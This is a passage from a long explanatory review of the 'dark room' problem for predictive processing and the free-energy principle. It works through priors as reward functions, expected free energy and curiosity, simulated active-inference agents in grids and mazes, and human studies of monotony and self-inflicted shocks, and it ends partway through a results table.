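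Van de Cruys and colleagues say that their account is highly testable because, once one specifies an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error. This condition is demanding, and they don't list a human being's initial expectations. In 2012, Clark had a similar concern that much of the human mind might depend on accidents of evolution and culture that the free-energy principle doesn't predict.

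In the other reply, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues accept the point about optimistic predictions and add that an agent concerned with long-term error has reason to seek information. They describe the free-energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses, not as a testable hypothesis. They concede that it may not explain the details of why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry. Sun and Firestone respond that one can still ask which mental phenomena a framework explains. To them, poetry and adventure seem much closer to the centre of the dark-room problem than eye movements, which Seth and colleagues cite as a success.

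Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, adds an objection about speed. In standard versions of the theory, only prediction errors travel up the brain's hierarchy, with no desires, drives or reward signals to supplement them. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the brain's guess was wrong, the brain must try many guesses before it finds the right one. If the signal specifies the whole difference between the guess and the elephant, it needs as much capacity as a description of the elephant would. Klein quotes a warning from a paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby that control by error is a "primitive and demonstrably inferior method". Friston had cited the same paper in 2012 for its theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it.

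Klein accepts that predictive models succeed in some areas, including the control of movement, so his objection doesn't rule out priors as goals. But it suggests that an animal facing a lion needs something faster than a long series of corrected guesses.

### Models that are wrong on purpose

The mountain-car agent succeeded because its model was wrong about the ordinary landscape. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the model's equations need not match those of the environment, and that the agent acts to conceal the difference. With an accurate model, the agent would have expected a car left alone to stay in the valley, and it would have had no error to remove.

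This helps to explain why Baltieri and Buckley blame the paradox mainly on the belief in accurate models. An agent that aims only for accuracy can easily achieve it in a dark room, but one whose model systematically overestimates how warm and well fed it will be has to keep acting to make the model true. Their diagnosis fits better with Friston's claim that the relevant model includes the body's needs than with his 2012 statement that an agent becomes an optimal model of its environment, with which it fits badly.

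Optimistic expectations distort perception if the agent perceives with the same model. Suppose a creature's model assigns a probability of 0.96 to being well fed, and a hunger pang has a probability of 0.9 if the creature is hungry and 0.1 if it is fed. After a pang, the creature assigns a 27% probability to being hungry. One that began with even odds would assign 90%. Klein mentions an extreme form of this problem in his notes to *What do predictive coders want?* and credits it to Wolfgang Schwartz. If we simply perceive what we predict, then we would act because we hallucinate that we have already reached the goal.

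Van de Cruys and colleagues say that an agent's beliefs should be an optimal mixture of prior optimism and sensory evidence, so strong enough evidence will correct the optimism. Many active-inference agents avoid the problem more directly by using one distribution for what they believe will happen and another, the prior preferences, for what they are trying to bring about. Such an agent can know that it is hungry and still aim to be fed. However, this separation looks a lot like the distinction between belief and desire that predictive processing was supposed to remove.

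### Priors and reward functions

The mathematics makes the resemblance to reward even closer. Take any reward r(o) for each observation o, and define a prior by

m(o) = exp(r(o)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprise of o, in natural units, is then

−log m(o) = log Z − r(o)

Since log Z is the same for every observation, lower surprise means higher reward. The creature that gave black a probability of 0.04 and each picture 0.24 behaves exactly like one that receives a reward of 0 for black and 1.79 for a picture. A person watching it choose between the rooms couldn't tell which description its designer had used.

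The equivalence holds only when the number of steps is fixed. If the agent can end the episode itself, the constant matters, because each observation adds some surprise and the agent can avoid more of it by stopping early. With a positive reward for pictures, the agent would instead have an incentive to continue.

Defenders sometimes present replacing reward with prior beliefs as an advantage. *What is value* shows how prior beliefs can replace cost functions in standard control problems. But cost functions can also replace prior beliefs, so the substitution doesn't explain where the goal came from. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) call predictive processing "anti-Humean" because it denies David Hume's view that action requires a desire as well as a belief. They report that critics use the dark room to argue that a universal theory of the mind will need desires at some point.

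Some researchers within active inference now accept the comparison with reward. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say that specifying a preference distribution is effectively designing a reward function. They also found that researchers had given little attention to how to choose the preference distribution. To study this, they trained ten agents of each of four kinds to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one, with 200 attempts per agent.

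Some agents had "hard" preferences, with nearly all the probability on one square, while others had "soft" ones that also gave some probability to nearby squares. The agents also differed in whether their preferences changed over time. Some had a different preference for each step, which marked out a route, while others preferred the final square at every step.

Agents with hard preferences for each step did best, and all ten reached the goal in every attempt from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft preferences for each step still failed occasionally late in training. Agents with a single preference were less reliable. Their success rate dropped sharply around the fiftieth attempt and then recovered, after which at least 60% of them reached the goal in most attempts. But they learned more about the grid and eventually found all six of the shortest routes. Soft preferences worked slightly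 better than hard ones in this group.

The failures came from how the agents scored plans. Part of the score was "risk", the divergence between where a plan would take an agent and where it preferred to be. Suppose the preference gives the final square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. Being certain to stand on one of those eight then has a risk of 6.64 bits, while having no idea which square one will be on has a risk of only 2.75 bits. A successful four-step plan spends three steps on the other eight squares, for a total risk of about 20 bits, while a four-step plan that the agent knows nothing about totals 11. The agents could therefore rate unfamiliar, failing plans above ones that worked, although other parts of their calculation partly compensated.

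The agents pursued the goal their designers gave them, but the shape of the preference had effects they would not have guessed from the goal alone. Designers face the same difficulty with reward functions. Torresan and colleagues compare hard and soft preferences to sparse and dense rewards, and their step-by-step preferences to reward shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards along the way. Writing the goal as a prior may still be convenient, since it puts goals and beliefs in the same units, but the designer has to choose the goal either way.

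### Preferences learned from experience

One way to avoid choosing is to let the agent learn its preferences. Van de Cruys and colleagues regard this as a strength of predictive processing. On their account, there is no sharp line between goals and beliefs, and experience can change a prediction from one to the other. For example, a child who thinks she is brilliant at mathematics treats this as a goal, but she may revise it like any other belief if she keeps finding that she is not that good.

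Torresan and colleagues leave learned preferences for future work. They note that active-inference agents generally can't learn what they should do, and suggest representing preferences with a distribution that the agent updates. In the simplest case, the agent keeps counts, as the agent without prior expectations did in the two rooms, except that the counts can start unequal.

Suppose a creature starts with expectations worth 100 past observations: 4 of black and 24 of each picture. These give the same probabilities as before, 0.04 and 0.24, so at first the creature avoids the dark. It is then locked in the dark room for 30 steps. This raises its count for black to 34, so black now has a surprise of 1.93 bits and each picture 2.44, and the creature stays in the room when the door opens. Expectations worth a million observations would also stop favoring the pictures after 200,000 steps in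 the dark. A learned preference for light only delays the creature's adjustment to the dark, and a longer history in the light makes the delay longer.

The reply from priors therefore needs some expectations that experience can't revise. Sims asks how a brain could have them. If the brain merely represents the body's needs as predictions, it isn't clear why prediction errors wouldn't change those predictions like any others. If the needs are fixed features of the body, such as its metabolism, they won't change, but one then has to explain how they affect the brain's calculations. Sims looks for an answer in the wider free-energy principle, which treats the whole body as part of the model, and concedes that much work remains.

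A mixture of fixed and learned expectations seems most plausible, and it resolves some of the difficult cases. For the lottery ticket, Sims suggests that a deeper expectation of being fed and having resources outweighs the unfamiliarity of wealth. In the example of the two rooms, a creature with a fixed expectation of warmth would leave a cold, dark room even if it had grown used to the dark, but it would not have that reason to leave a warm one.

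People can give an artificial agent a goal by choosing its experience instead of specifying the goal directly. Friston and colleagues did this with the mountain-car agent by controlling what it saw before the test. An engineer could similarly fill an agent's record with examples before letting it act. This works as long as the examples outweigh what the agent sees later, or the engineer prevents further learning.

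Fixed expectations also make new things less attractive. If the creature's model gives each picture in a third room a probability of 0.001, seeing one produces about 10 bits of surprise, far more than either familiar room does. The creature that left the dark room because it expected four pictures therefore has a strong reason to avoid the third room.

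## The reply from expected free energy

Many active-inference agents choose between plans by their expected free energy, written G, and favour plans with a low G. What the agent might learn in a third room lowers the G of a plan to go there, whereas it makes no difference to an agent that judges observations only by their surprise.

### Two ways to write the score

For one future step of a plan,

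G = −E[log p(o|C)] − E[KL[q(s|o) || q(s)]]

Each E is an average over the observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan. In the first term, p(o|C) is the probability of observation o under the agent's prior preferences, which are encoded by the numbers C. The term is therefore the average surprise of the predicted observations, with the preferences serving as the model. Champion, Bowman and colleagues point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that some older papers confused p(o|C) with the probability of o under the agent's generative model.

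The second term is the information gain. q(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden state before it sees o, and q(s|o) is its belief afterwards. The divergence between them measures how much o would change that belief. The agent can't know in advance what it will see, but it can often tell that an observation will reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state. A larger gain makes G smaller. For a plan with several steps, the agent adds up the scores of the steps.

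Many papers write the same quantity as risk plus ambiguity:

G = KL[q(o) || p(o|C)] + E[H(o|s)]

Risk is the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the entropy of the observations given the hidden state, averaged over hidden states. It is the noise that would remain even if the agent knew the state.

A little algebra turns one form into the other. The average surprise in the first term is a cross-entropy, so it equals H(o) plus the risk. The information gain equals H(o) minus the ambiguity, because an observation is informative to the extent that it varies for reasons other than noise. Subtracting the gain from the average surprise cancels H(o) and leaves risk plus ambiguity. Champion and colleagues prove that this holds if a plan affects observations only through the hidden states and the agent would update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

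Designers can also state preferences over hidden states instead of observations, and calculate the risk from those preferences. Champion and colleagues show that this version is never smaller than G, as long as states produce observations the same way in the preferred and predicted futures. The two are equal when every observation reveals the state.

When observations are less reliable, preferences over states and preferences over readings can be incompatible. Champion and colleagues give an example that amounts to a sensor with two readings, each of which is right 60% of the time. Suppose an agent prefers to see the first reading 80% of the time. Even if it were always in the first state, it would see that reading only 60% of the time. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. An agent can still plan with preferences over readings alone, but a designer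 who needs both kinds should choose the preferences over states first and calculate the preferences over readings from them.

### The two rooms, with something to learn

In the two-room example, a creature with a preference of 0.30 for black and 0.175 for each of four pictures never left the dark, because its surprise was 1.74 bits there and 2.51 bits in the light. Now suppose the lit room contains a single card that never changes, and the creature doesn't know which of the four pictures is on it. Looking at the card would narrow four equally likely possibilities to one, a gain of 2 bits. The visit scores 2.51 − 2 = 0.51, better than the dark room's 1.74, so the creature goes in. Once it has seen the card, it has nothing more to learn, so the light scores 2.51 again and the creature returns to the dark.

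| Room | Surprise under preferences | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 |
| Lit, fixed card not yet seen | 2.51 | 2 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Lit, fixed card already seen | 2.51 | 0 | 2.51 | 0 | 2.51 |
| Lit, new picture each step, modelled as noise | 2.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 2 | 2.51 |
| Lit, new picture each step, modelled as a new hidden state | 2.51 | 2 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

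The score of 0.51 equals the surprise of the earlier creature that registered only "light" and "dark". The information gain offsets the surprise added by telling the pictures apart, but only while the creature doesn't know which one it will see.

In the last two rows, the lit room shows a new random picture at every step. If we model "being in the lit room" as the hidden state and the pictures as noise, the creature learns nothing about the state from seeing a picture, and it stays in the dark room. If we instead model each picture as a new state of the world that the observation reveals, every picture provides 2 bits of information, and the creature watches forever, much as a curious agent watches a television that shows random images.

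The two models assign the same probability to every possible sequence of pictures, so the creature could never learn from experience which model is right. Its behaviour therefore depends on how the designer divided the world into states and noise.

A more natural case lies between a card that never changes and one that changes at every step. At each step, there is a 2% chance that someone replaces the card with one drawn at random from the four, so the creature gradually becomes less sure which card is in the lit room. A visit is worthwhile when the creature's uncertainty exceeds 0.78 bits, the difference between the light and the dark, which happens on the tenth step after its last look. If it plans one step at a time, it will spend most of its life in the dark and go out regularly to check the card.

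### States and parameters

An agent can also be unsure about its model, for example about how often each picture appears or where a door leads. Expected learning about the model is usually called novelty. Torresan and colleagues gave their grid-world agents a version of G that includes two novelty terms alongside risk and ambiguity. One is the expected information gain about how states produce observations, and the other is about how actions change states.

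Novelty can make random pictures worth watching even for a creature that treats them as noise, because it may not yet know their frequencies. Suppose it starts with a count of one for each of the four pictures. The first picture it sees then provides 0.44 bits of information about the frequencies. After 100 pictures, 25 of each, the next provides only 0.02 bits. Neither amount outweighs the 0.78 bits by which the creature prefers the dark. But a creature that preferred black and each picture equally would choose the pictures, and would always have a slight reason to keep watching.

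Whether something counts as a state or a parameter is partly up to the designer, so the unchanging card could be either. In practice, parameters are usually things an agent expects to stay the same while it learns about them.

### What information gain can and cannot pay for

Information gain can bring an agent out of a dark room if the agent could learn something elsewhere, but it can't keep the agent out unless the world keeps changing. The creature can expect to learn at most 2 bits about the fixed card (its initial uncertainty), however long it looks, but being in the light adds 0.78 bits of surprise at every step.

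Strong preferences can also prevent the first visit. With four equally likely cards, looking scores better than staying in the dark only if the creature's preference for black is less than four times its preference for each picture. A creature that gave black a probability of 0.9 and each picture 0.025 would score the unseen card at 3.32 and the dark at 0.15, so it would never look.

The third room, where the creature gave each picture a probability of 0.001, remains unattractive for the same reason. If the room held one unknown card out of 16, the gain would be 4 bits and the score about 6, compared with 2.06 for the familiar pictures. Curiosity and preference are measured in the same units, so the designer's choice of preferences also determines how much curiosity can influence the agent's behavior.

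Daniel Little and Friedrich Sommer's 2013 commentary, *Maximal mutual information, not minimal entropy, for escaping the "Dark Room"*, proposed that agents maximize mutual information. They found it unsatisfying to rely on an evolved prior to keep agents out of the dark room. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and for observations and hidden states it equals the information gain, H(o) − E[H(o|s)]. It is zero in the dark, where observations don't vary, and in pure noise, where they reveal nothing about hidden states. It is high only when observations vary and the agent can trace the variation to its causes. Maximizing mutual information alone would give an agent no reason to return to the dark, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to eat either.

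### Where the information term comes from

Defenders of the free-energy principle have often presented curiosity as a consequence of the principle. On this view, an agent must minimize free energy, and because it can't yet observe the future, it must minimize the free energy it expects. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) still describes expected free energy (G) as the total variational free energy an agent expects if it follows a plan.

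Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show that this is not what the formula says. To extend variational free energy into the future, they keep its definition and average over the observations that a plan is likely to produce. They call the result the free energy of the future:

FEF = E[log q(s|o) − log p(o, s)]

Here p(o, s) is a version of the agent's model that includes its preferences. Expected free energy is

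G = E[log q(s) − log p(o, s)]

G differs from the free energy of the future only in that it contains the belief before the observation, q(s), instead of the belief after it, q(s|o). The average of log q(s|o) − log q(s) is the information gain, so G is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that G includes curiosity by construction.

They also split the free energy of the future into two parts:

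FEF = −E[log p(o|s)] + information gain

In this form, the information gain has a plus sign, so a plan that would change the agent's beliefs scores worse, which discourages exploration. Variational free energy likewise penalizes moving beliefs away from the prior during perception, where the penalty keeps an agent from changing its beliefs too much after one observation.

An agent with no preferences scores the future using its own predictions. Its free energy of the future is ambiguity plus information gain, which sum to H(o), the entropy of what it expects to see. An unseen card scores 2 bits, random pictures score 2 bits under either model, and the dark room scores 0. The most direct extension of free energy into the future therefore brings back the dark-room problem. If the agent has preferences over observations and infers states exactly, the free energy of the future reduces to the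 average surprise under those preferences. Gaining information then doesn't affect the score, but the creature in the example still stays in the dark.

Millidge and colleagues also point out that the free energy of the future is never smaller than the expected surprise under the agent's preferences, so lowering it limits that surprise, as lowering variational free energy limits present surprise. G, however, is usually below the expected surprise, and an agent can lower G by learning more without making its observations any less surprising. For the unseen card, G is 0.51 while the expected surprise is 2.51.

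None of this makes G a bad objective, and Millidge and colleagues don't claim that it does. They propose an alternative, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it wants. It has the same information gain as G and becomes ordinary variational free energy once the agent has made its observation, so an agent could use it for both perception and planning. But it equals G without the ambiguity term, which leaves only the values in the table's risk column. An agent that used it would score random pictures at 0.51 even if it treated them as noise, and would leave the dark room to watch static. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that their objective favours states with less certain outcomes, which they regard as additional exploration.

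Later work has largely accepted that variational and expected free energy are different. Champion and colleagues distinguish them and cite a 2023 paper by Friston and others that does the same. The remaining disagreement is about whether G has some other justification. A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston derives a version of G by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states at some future time. Champion and colleagues note that this justifies only the version with preferences over states. They found no rigorous justification for the version with preferences over observations, although that is the version from which they could derive all four common formulas.

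Friston and colleagues (2023) argue from the physics of systems with almost no random fluctuations, in which observations lose practically no information about states. In these systems, the different formulas for G agree and ambiguity is close to zero. They keep the ambiguity term in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations and behave like these systems. This is a reason to find the term useful, but it doesn't derive the term for an agent with noisy senses. Champion and colleagues regard that more general case as open.

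### Curiosity as a prior

A more recent group of papers derives G by changing the agent's model instead of the quantity it minimizes. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, treat planning as a kind of inference, in which the agent asks which actions are probable given that the future goes as it prefers. They multiply the agent's model by its preferences and by three additional factors that they call epistemic priors:

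- The prior on plans increases with the entropy of the states a plan could lead to, which favours keeping options open.
- The prior on states decreases with the entropy of the observations in a state, which favours places where the agent can see clearly.
- The prior on combinations of states and observations increases with how much they would teach the agent about its parameters.

With these priors, the ordinary variational free energy of the enlarged model equals the average G of the agent's plans plus a complexity term for how much its beliefs change. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) give a revised proof and test the method in a paper also called *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to three groups of model parameters.

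The result answers part of the objection by Millidge and colleagues, since a single objective can now cover perception and planning. But unlike ordinary priors, which are settled before inference begins, epistemic priors depend on beliefs the agent is still working out. De Vries and colleagues also chose them to produce the terms in G. The theorem shows that a free-energy minimizer with these priors will be curious, but not that every free-energy minimizer must have them. This is much like the suggestion that animals explore because they expect themselves to explore, except that here the expectation is precise enough to test in a machine.

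Nuijten and colleagues first tested it in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of the two arms. A cue in the opposite direction showed which arm held the reward. Agents with epistemic priors visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. Two versions of the agent without these priors never visited the cue and chose the correct arm 48% and 52% of the time.

The second maze was less predictable. An agent could settle for a safe outcome worth 0.33 or try for a goal worth 1, at the risk of losing 1 if it went to the wrong place. A cue revealed the goal but then dropped the agent at a random location, so its best next move depended on where it landed.

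| Method | Visited the cue | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% |
| Sophisticated inference (searches a tree of possible future beliefs) | 100% | 94% |
| Standard expected free energy | 66% | 61% |
| No epistemic priors, corrected for chance events | 0% | 17% |
| No epistemic priors, uncorrected | 0% | 0% |

Standard expected free energy did worse than the two best methods even though it rewards information, because it scores fixed sequences of actions. A fixed sequence can't include an instruction such as "turn left if I land here", so the agent underestimates the cue's value. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, used the same maze to separate the need to seek information from the need to act on it. Agents without an epistemic term didn't look for information, and agents whose later actions couldn't depend on later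 states didn't reliably use what they had learned to reach the goal.

In a third test, an agent had to find a key and unlock a door while seeing only the squares around it. It succeeded 89% of the time with or without epistemic priors. The key and the door came into view as the agent moved about, so it didn't need to take actions just to gain information.

In both mazes, the cue helped the agent get something it already wanted, so a planner that took full account of how its own beliefs would change could visit the cue for the reward alone. *Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026), which used G to choose questions and treatments in experiments on human participants, similarly describes using G one step at a time as a helpful heuristic that is generally inferior to planning ahead explicitly. In the dark room, the creature has no use for knowing what is on the fixed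 card, because it prefers the dark whatever the card shows. An agent that valued information only as a means would never look, but the agent that minimizes G does, because its designer has made learning valuable in itself.

### Two uncertain food sources

An agent that values information may still stay in one place. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated agents on a grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source had a 20% chance of switching between full and empty at each step. An agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it, and elsewhere its readings about that source were no better than chance. It lost one unit of energy per step, gained 15 from a full source, could store up to 30, and died at zero.

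The active-inference agent preferred all positions and energy levels equally, except that it gave zero energy a probability of one in a million. A setting called precision determined how consistently it chose the plans with the lowest G. At the highest precision tested, it spent 99.8% of its time at one source and survived an average of 4,883 steps. At the lowest, it wandered over most of the grid and usually visited both sources, but survived only 539 steps.

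The agent stayed because one source provided both food and clear observations. At a source, the agent's reading about that source has no noise, while anywhere else each of the two readings has an entropy of 1 bit. Leaving therefore increases ambiguity by 1 bit per step.

Rewarding information gain directly would probably not have sent the agent to the other corner. Because the food source underneath the agent may change at any time, each look at it provides 0.72 bits. A look at the other source provides 1 bit after a long absence, but that source is eight steps away, and staying for those eight steps provides almost 5.8 bits. The food source is like the lit room with a picture that counts as a new hidden state at every step, because the agent can keep learning about it forever without learning anything that lasts. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active-inference agents to explore more widely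 in environments where the uncertainty is spread out.

They compared this agent with one that follows the maximum occupancy principle, which tells an agent to keep its future paths as varied as possible. In their simulations, the maximum-occupancy agent maximized only the entropy of its future actions. It had no preferred observations and no reward for information. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so the entropy of its actions is zero. The agent therefore looked for food when its energy was below about 15 units and moved around freely when it had more.

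To make the comparison fair, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose the precision at which the active-inference agent lived about as long and acted about as unpredictably as the maximum-occupancy agent.

| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from the nearest source | 42% | 22% |

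The active-inference agent traveled between the sources less often than the maximum-occupancy agent at every precision. An agent based on empowerment, which seeks states where its actions have the most influence on what it will observe, also stayed near one source. However, it planned only five steps ahead, so it couldn't take the other source into account.

The results for active inference also depend on the penalty for being dead. An agent that plans far ahead needs a value for G in states where its life has ended. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote calculate that a preference of one in a million for zero energy implies a penalty of about 1,382. With that penalty, the agent lived much longer but was very cautious and used a smaller part of the grid. With a penalty of zero and low or moderate precision, it rated being nearly dead above being well fed. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a penalty of 100 in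 the main comparison because the agent then both survived and explored. By their own formula, this corresponds to a preference of 0.37 for being dead, so the agent in the comparison was less averse to death than its stated preferences implied. At high precision, the size of the penalty made almost no difference.

The maximum-occupancy agent has no such number to adjust, but it also relies on assumptions about death. Its designers gave death a value of zero and the living a choice of actions, which functions as a preference for survival. For Kiefer, the main difference between the two approaches is that the constraint keeping the agent alive is explicit in active inference and implicit in maximum occupancy.

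An agent that maximized the variety of its actions would have no reason to avoid darkness itself. Suppose that in the two-room example it can always either stay or change rooms. Its future choices are then equally varied in both rooms, so it picks at random and spends half its time in each. It would avoid the dark room only if entering left it with fewer available actions, for example because the door locked behind it.

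## The reply from falling prediction error, and how people respond to monotony

An agent that scores plans by expected free energy has a reason to look at an unfamiliar card, but the score doesn't explain why people enjoy finding things out. In *The feeling of grip*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017) propose that the explanation lies in how fast prediction error falls. They accept that hunger and thirst would drive a creature out of a dark room, but think this leaves play and curiosity unexplained. On their account, a creature feels good when its errors fall faster than it has learned to expect, and bad when they fall more slowly. A creature in a dark room soon has no error left to reduce, so it gets bored.

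### Feeling as a rate of change

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, give an earlier, formal version of the idea. They define valence, the positive or negative character of an emotion, as the negative rate of change of free energy F over time t:

valence = −dF/dt

Valence is positive while free energy falls and negative while it rises. Joffily and Coricelli define particular emotions by whether this change is speeding up or slowing down. A creature hopes when its free energy falls faster and faster, and is happy when the fall slows. It fears when its free energy rises faster and faster, and is unhappy when the rise slows. Relief comes when a rise turns into a fall, and disappointment when a fall turns into a rise.

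Constant free energy is neutral at any level. When the counting agent from the two-room example starts out in the dark, its surprise over the first four steps is 2.3, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0 bits. By this definition the agent is happy because its surprise is falling, though by less each time. Once black is fully predictable, the agent feels neither good nor bad, so the dark room no longer attracts it, but it has no reason to leave.

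In Joffily and Coricelli's simulations, valence controls how quickly an agent learns, not which actions it chooses. The agent watched 320 plays of a slot machine that paid a dollar half the time at first, then switched between paying 90% and 10% of the time every 20 plays, and finally went back to half. An agent that assumed constant odds kept estimating about 50%. When negative valence made the agent less sure of its estimate, and so quicker to revise it, its estimates followed the switches. This shows that the rate of change can be a useful signal for a learner, but an agent that only watches can't show curiosity.

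Kiverstein and colleagues give valence a role in action. When errors fall more slowly than expected, the creature should lose confidence in what it is doing and try something else. Their example is someone who joins a swimming class that is too advanced, makes no progress and leaves to find one for beginners. They also add a comparison between the actual and expected rates at which errors fall, so a dark room can be unpleasant as well as neutral.

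### Low error and falling error

Suppose a creature can spend five moments in any of four rooms, and it expects its prediction error to fall by 0.5 from each moment to the next, or 2 in total.

| Room | Prediction error at each moment | Total error | Total fall | Fall compared with expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Random pictures | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 0 | −2 |
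| Hard puzzle | 4, 3.75, 3.5, 3.25, 3 | 17.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Easier puzzle | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 10 | 4 | +2 |

An agent that minimizes the level of its prediction error chooses the dark room. An agent rewarded when its error falls chooses the easier puzzle, because its error doesn't fall in the dark room or with the random pictures. For the same reason, it doesn't get stuck watching a noisy television, as some curious agents do. Once it solves the puzzle, its error stays at 0, so it has a reason to look for another.

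Kiverstein and colleagues point to robots that work in a similar way. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and other researchers built systems that explore part of their environment for as long as they make progress there. The systems stop exploring what they have mastered or can't learn, and tend to move from simple skills to harder ones.

The −2 for the dark room depends on the creature continuing to expect progress. According to Kiverstein and colleagues, creatures learn how fast to expect their errors to fall from how fast they fell in the past. A creature that stayed in the dark long enough would learn to expect no fall, and the room would become neutral again. The counting agent's learned preferences failed to keep it out of the dark for the same reason.

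A defender could say that some expectation of progress is permanent. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (2024) comes close to this by treating the tendency to improve one's grip on a situation as a basic concern of all living things. But the third reply then depends on the first, because it relies on a fixed prior, and that prior needs the same kind of independent evidence.

### Raising error in order to lower it

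The table leaves out how the creature gets into each room. If it starts in the dark and goes to the easier puzzle, its errors are 0, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. The rise at the door cancels the four falls, so the total change is zero. This is true of any sequence that ends at the value where it began, because the changes add up to the difference between the first value and the last. An agent that simply added up its valence, as Joffily and Coricelli define it, would gain nothing by leaving the dark to solve a puzzle.

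The agent might even seek out a dark room. Moving from the random pictures to a dark room it already knows would lower its error by 4 in one step, while each step of the puzzle lowers it by 1, so an impatient agent of this kind would choose the dark room.

For a trip to the puzzle to be worthwhile, the rise in error has to count for less than the falls. A designer can arrange this by measuring progress within each activity and ignoring jumps between activities. Comparing changes in error with an expected rate can have the same effect. If the creature knows that starting a puzzle will raise its error by 4, the rise is no worse than expected, and the creature finishes 2 ahead. Kiverstein and colleagues say that even a large, sudden error can feel good when it is part of a general decline, and that creatures sometimes enjoy creating more error. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive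 Feelings*, link valence to the expected rate of error reduction, which could explain why a puzzle is attractive before a person starts solving it.

Clark calls creatures that look for falling error "slope-chasers". Marc Malmdorf Andersen, a cognitive scientist at Aarhus University, and three colleagues argued in 2023 that people at play also set up uncertainty so that they can enjoy resolving it, which the magazine Big Think describes as slope-building. Children who have gone down a slide often enough start trying to climb up it. A marathon runner could walk a few blocks from the start to the finish, but runs the longer route, which leaves the result in doubt.

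Whether a theory of error minimization allows this depends on what the creature is minimizing. If it is total error over a lifetime, a temporary rise is acceptable as long as it prevents a larger amount of error later. The easier puzzle produces 10 units of error, so what the creature learns from it must prevent more than 10 later. Learning to swim might do that, but it is hard to see how the hundredth crossword would.

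Andersen suggests that fun is the best signal a creature has that it is learning efficiently. Evolution could then have made falling error pleasant because learning is usually useful, and people would pursue the pleasure even when it isn't. This is plausible, but it means that pleasure moves a person to do the crossword, and minimizing long-term error explains only why people feel that pleasure. Kiverstein and colleagues seem willing to give up strict minimization. They write that organisms don't try to reduce error as much as possible, and that they care about how fast error falls as well as how much of it there is. Such a creature has a reason to leave the dark room, but the theory no longer explains its behaviour by low error alone.

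The account also risks explaining too much. Deterding, Andersen and colleagues (2022) use it in *Mastering uncertainty* to explain why players enjoy uncertain success in video games. They say that current theories, which favour challenges matched to a player's skill, struggle to explain why people also like very easy and very hard games. The account can explain both by appealing to the rate of progress a player expects, since even a hard game may go better than feared. But unless researchers measure that expected rate separately, they can choose a value that fits any game people like. Play can also have simpler motives. Elizabeth Bonawitz, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, told Big Think that a baby playing peekaboo may mainly be bonding with its mother.

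### People with nothing to do

In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal put people in conditions close to those of the dark room. They paid students to lie on a bed in a small lit room, wearing translucent goggles that blurred everything and gloves and cuffs that limited touch. The students could get up for meals and to use the toilet, but few lasted more than a few days.

Although the room was bright, it counts as a dark room because very little in it changed. It also resembled Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room, which meets every bodily need, so expectations about food and warmth can't explain why the students left. They could have left because they expected varied sights and sounds, or because they had nothing to learn and no prediction error to reduce.

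In *Just think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) left people alone for much shorter periods. In one of their 11 studies, students first tried an electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. They then spent 15 minutes in a bare room, where they were told to entertain themselves with their thoughts and could press a button to repeat the shock. Among the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid it, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed the button at least once. One man pressed it 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people would rather do something unpleasant than nothing.

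Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, reanalyzed the data and disagreed. Most of the 42 participants never shocked themselves, and only 17% shocked themselves more than twice. On average, participants found their thoughts somewhat enjoyable and the shock only slightly unpleasant. Of the 18 who pressed the button, 14 mentioned curiosity about the shock or its effects, and 4 mentioned boredom. In a reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) maintained that people hadn't enjoyed deliberate thinking very much, even with time to prepare.

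If people press the button to escape from monotony, they should choose the least painful shock that relieves it. Eder, Maas and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022). They first adjusted the shock to be slightly painful for each person.

| Experiment | People analysed | What the buttons did | Share who shocked themselves |
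|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | Mild, familiar, strong or random shock | 88.6% |
| 2 | 59 | The same, after trying each button once | 79.7% |
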